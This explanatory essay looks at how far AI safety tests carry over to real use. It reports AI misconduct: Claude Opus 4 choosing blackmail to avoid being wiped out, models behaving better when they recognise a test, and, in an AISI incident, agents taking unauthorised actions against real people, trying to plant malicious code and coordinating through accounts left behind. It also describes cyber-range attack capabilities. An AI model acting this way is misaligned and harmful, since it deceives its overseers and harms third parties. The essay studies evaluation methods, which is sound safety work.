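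Some models chose blackmail. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs, according to a later Anthropic post quoted in skybrian-links' *Teaching Claude why*. One model wrote in its reasoning that using the affair "could be considered blackmail" but went ahead because being wiped would end its ability to serve its goal.

The result shows that the failure exists, and 96% is far too high to explain as an occasional slip. But the figure comes from running the same few situations many times, so it measures how reliably those situations produce blackmail. It is not an estimate of how often a model would blackmail someone during ordinary office work.

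### The comparison with apes

A group at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, thought researchers were drawing much stronger conclusions than such tests allowed. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) examined studies of "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers do not want, and compared this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

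Washoe, a chimpanzee, learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Her trainers recorded such combinations without working out how often a suitable one would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim's signs, and that many of Nim's longer utterances were repetitive requests for things such as oranges. Funding for the research collapsed after he published his results.

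Summerfield and colleagues found a similar reliance on anecdote in research on scheming. In one often-repeated story, from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, the model tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve an anti-bot puzzle, and pretended to be blind. People who retell it seldom mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the web browser for the model.

Summerfield and colleagues also objected that many studies lacked control conditions. In some experiments, testers told a model to achieve its goal at all costs and then told it to shut down. The model sometimes kept going, which looked like self-preservation. As a control, they proposed a harmless equivalent in which a model is instructed to recommend one dessert and then learns that another is better. If the model was just as inconsistent about desserts, the shutdown experiment would have measured how it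 handles conflicting instructions.

One criticism of the blackmail study was that its scenario steered the models towards blackmail. Anthropic had acknowledged in its supplementary material that the scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. The study therefore showed that models could resort to blackmail, but revealed little about how inclined they were to do so.

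This is a good objection to reading the 96% as a forecast, but a weaker one to running the test. Engineers crash cars into walls to learn what happens in a crash, even though most journeys don't include one. Nobody told the models to blackmail Kyle. They had a goal and an opportunity, and an AI agent with access to a company's email could have both too.

Summerfield and colleagues anticipated several replies. One is that a model capable of scheming is dangerous however little propensity it has to scheme. They answered that the danger is of a different order, because people can tell a compliant model what to do. That is reassuring only if those people mean well. Another reply is that scheming could be so harmful that researchers should accept weaker evidence of it. They answered that the importance of an outcome should not affect the assessment of whether it is happening. They are right, but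 a developer who considers scheming unlikely can still take precautions against it because the harm could be so great.

Later researchers have accepted much of the criticism. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) agrees that experiments may show only abilities that testers can draw out by prompting, and that the scenarios are often unrealistic. It still concludes that the results point to concerning behaviour, and it looks for incidents in real use. *SchemeArena* (2026) separates propensity from capability by testing what agents do on their own and how well they scheme when given guidance. Its agents still work in an artificial world, where another language model makes up the output of every tool they use.

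### Models that recognise a test

Another problem arises if the model can tell that it is in an artificial world. During safety tests in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 told researchers that it thought they were testing it and added, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening" (Nolan, *‘I think you’re testing me’*, 2025). The evaluation company Apollo Research found signs of such awareness in 41.1% of its samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast. OpenAI's system card for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026), reported more signs of it, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*.

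Summerfield and colleagues criticised an earlier study for claiming that models "know" when they are being evaluated. Researchers in that study had shown models transcripts and asked whether each came from a test. Summerfield and colleagues pointed out that a program that sorts photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes does not know whether its own computer is indoors. Sonnet 4.5's remark is harder to dismiss this way because it was about the conversation the model was having.

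Whatever a model knows, however, its test results will not carry over to ordinary use if its behaviour changes in response to features found only in tests. In the blackmail study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed someone in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. The study did not assign these beliefs at random, so something else could have caused part of the difference. But the gap is large, and it suggests that a model could do better in tests than in real use.

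A model's ability to recognise tests also weakens the limit given by the rule of three. Suppose a model passes 300 tests without a failure, but recognises 41% of them as tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 177 are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, so the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 1% to about 1.7%. If it recognised every test, the results would set no limit. Testers can't make this correction reliably, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

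A model that takes its situation for fiction may also behave worse than it would in real use. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, suggests that Claude treated the blackmail prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories tend to. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. Testers therefore cannot assume either that the true rate of misbehaviour is higher than the measured rate or that it is lower.

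### Training on the test

The obvious way to remove the faults that red-teamers find is to train the model on similar cases. Kutasov and colleagues tried this with Claude Sonnet 4. They wrote thousands of scenarios in which an AI had a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI refused to act unethically. The model's average rate of misbehaviour on three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%.

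Training on transcripts in which the AI also discussed its ethical reasons worked better, cutting the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of them cut it to about 1%. But training on scenarios so close to the tests did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits covering a wider range of situations. The model had improved on the test without improving much in general, which made the test less useful for detecting the problem.

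Training on a different set of conversations carried over better. In these, the user rather than the AI faces an ethical dilemma, and the AI gives careful advice. This training reduced misbehaviour on the three tests as much as the larger set of test-like scenarios had, with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on the audit. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on stories about AIs behaving well and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

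Two models can therefore get nearly the same score on a test and behave differently outside it. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% without such training. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike the test. For Opus 4.5, the blackmail test was closer to the unseen domain in the earlier Bayesian example, so Opus 4.5's score is better evidence of how it behaves in general. Kutasov and colleagues still warn that this score does not guarantee the model is safe in every situation.

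OpenAI has reported a similar improvement. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, it built a test of whether a model given a very difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. The 0% result is stronger evidence if there were many trials and the model had not trained on similar cases. OpenAI later revised its system card to clarify which tests it had built after training and how this kind of test related to the training.

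### Attacks on simulated networks

Attack tests differ from real attacks mostly in the target. AISI runs many of these tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. One range, The Last Ones, represents a company network. A complete attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* concludes that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access. The range lacked the defensive software and people watching for intruders that many real networks have, and it did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI therefore could not say whether the model would succeed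 against a well-defended system.

Mythos Preview failed on another range, Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial control system. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the office part of the network. The warning was justified. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the same model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10.

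AISI then built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for Zero Energy, the hardest so far, which has much stronger security and whose designers did not deliberately leave a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12 of its runs. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168.

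The lack of a planted route matters because a range with one is guaranteed to have a solution, and the solver only has to find it. The designers of Zero Energy did not have a solution in mind, so the models had to discover weaknesses that nobody had planted.

The calculation behind the rule of three also works for successes. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. That is a strong result for Zero Energy, but all 12 runs used the same network, so they are a sample of one as evidence about networks in general.

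*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) also reports AISI's list of differences between Zero Energy and real targets. Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers but no security team to respond to an attack. Some protections were off for technical reasons, and the software lacked recent security updates. A set-up mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The developers' safeguards on the models were also disabled, so the results do not show what a member of the public could get the models to do.

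Most of these differences made the attack easier, but others may have made it harder, so not every difference between a test and the world is a reason to lower the estimate. Zero Energy was small and tidy, with no real users' mistakes or forgotten old equipment to exploit. AISI also noted that a larger budget or a person guiding the model could have improved the results.

Failure also matters less in a simulation, where a model can start again, than in an attack on a real company, where it may alert the defenders. But a criminal who doesn't care which company is the victim can move on to another. If each attack has a 5% chance of success, at least one of 100 independent attacks is almost certain to succeed. A low success rate in a test is therefore not very reassuring if the model can attack many targets cheaply.

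### Real software and real people

Some tests use real systems. The security company Irregular asked GPT-6 Astra to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium, 39% of the hard and none of the "elite". The higher score on hard challenges than on medium ones suggests that the labels are a poor guide to what a model finds difficult. AISI had several models look for faults in a test copy of its own research platform, and its staff fixed the real faults they found. Together with the attack on HAWK, these results show that models can find weaknesses outside simulations. They do not show how an attack would go if defenders were fighting back.

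In July 2026, a cyber test run by AISI accidentally reached real people. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with several models. It had given them internet access to download tools and switched off some of the developers' safeguards. In 10 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer.

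This is better evidence of propensity than the blackmail study, because nobody had written a story with deception as the solution. The agents' only instruction was to solve the challenge. But a mistake in the instructions sometimes led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed, which pushed them towards breaking the rules. Others misbehaved even with correct instructions. AISI could not establish when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world, and found no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing.

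Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, but this isn't a reliable estimate of how often such behaviour occurs, even in this test, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

The attack failed when a maintainer became suspicious and refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm. But it thought that in several cases harm had been only narrowly avoided, and that this had depended on people being alert. The simulated networks had no such people, so a model's success there could not show whether it would get past them.
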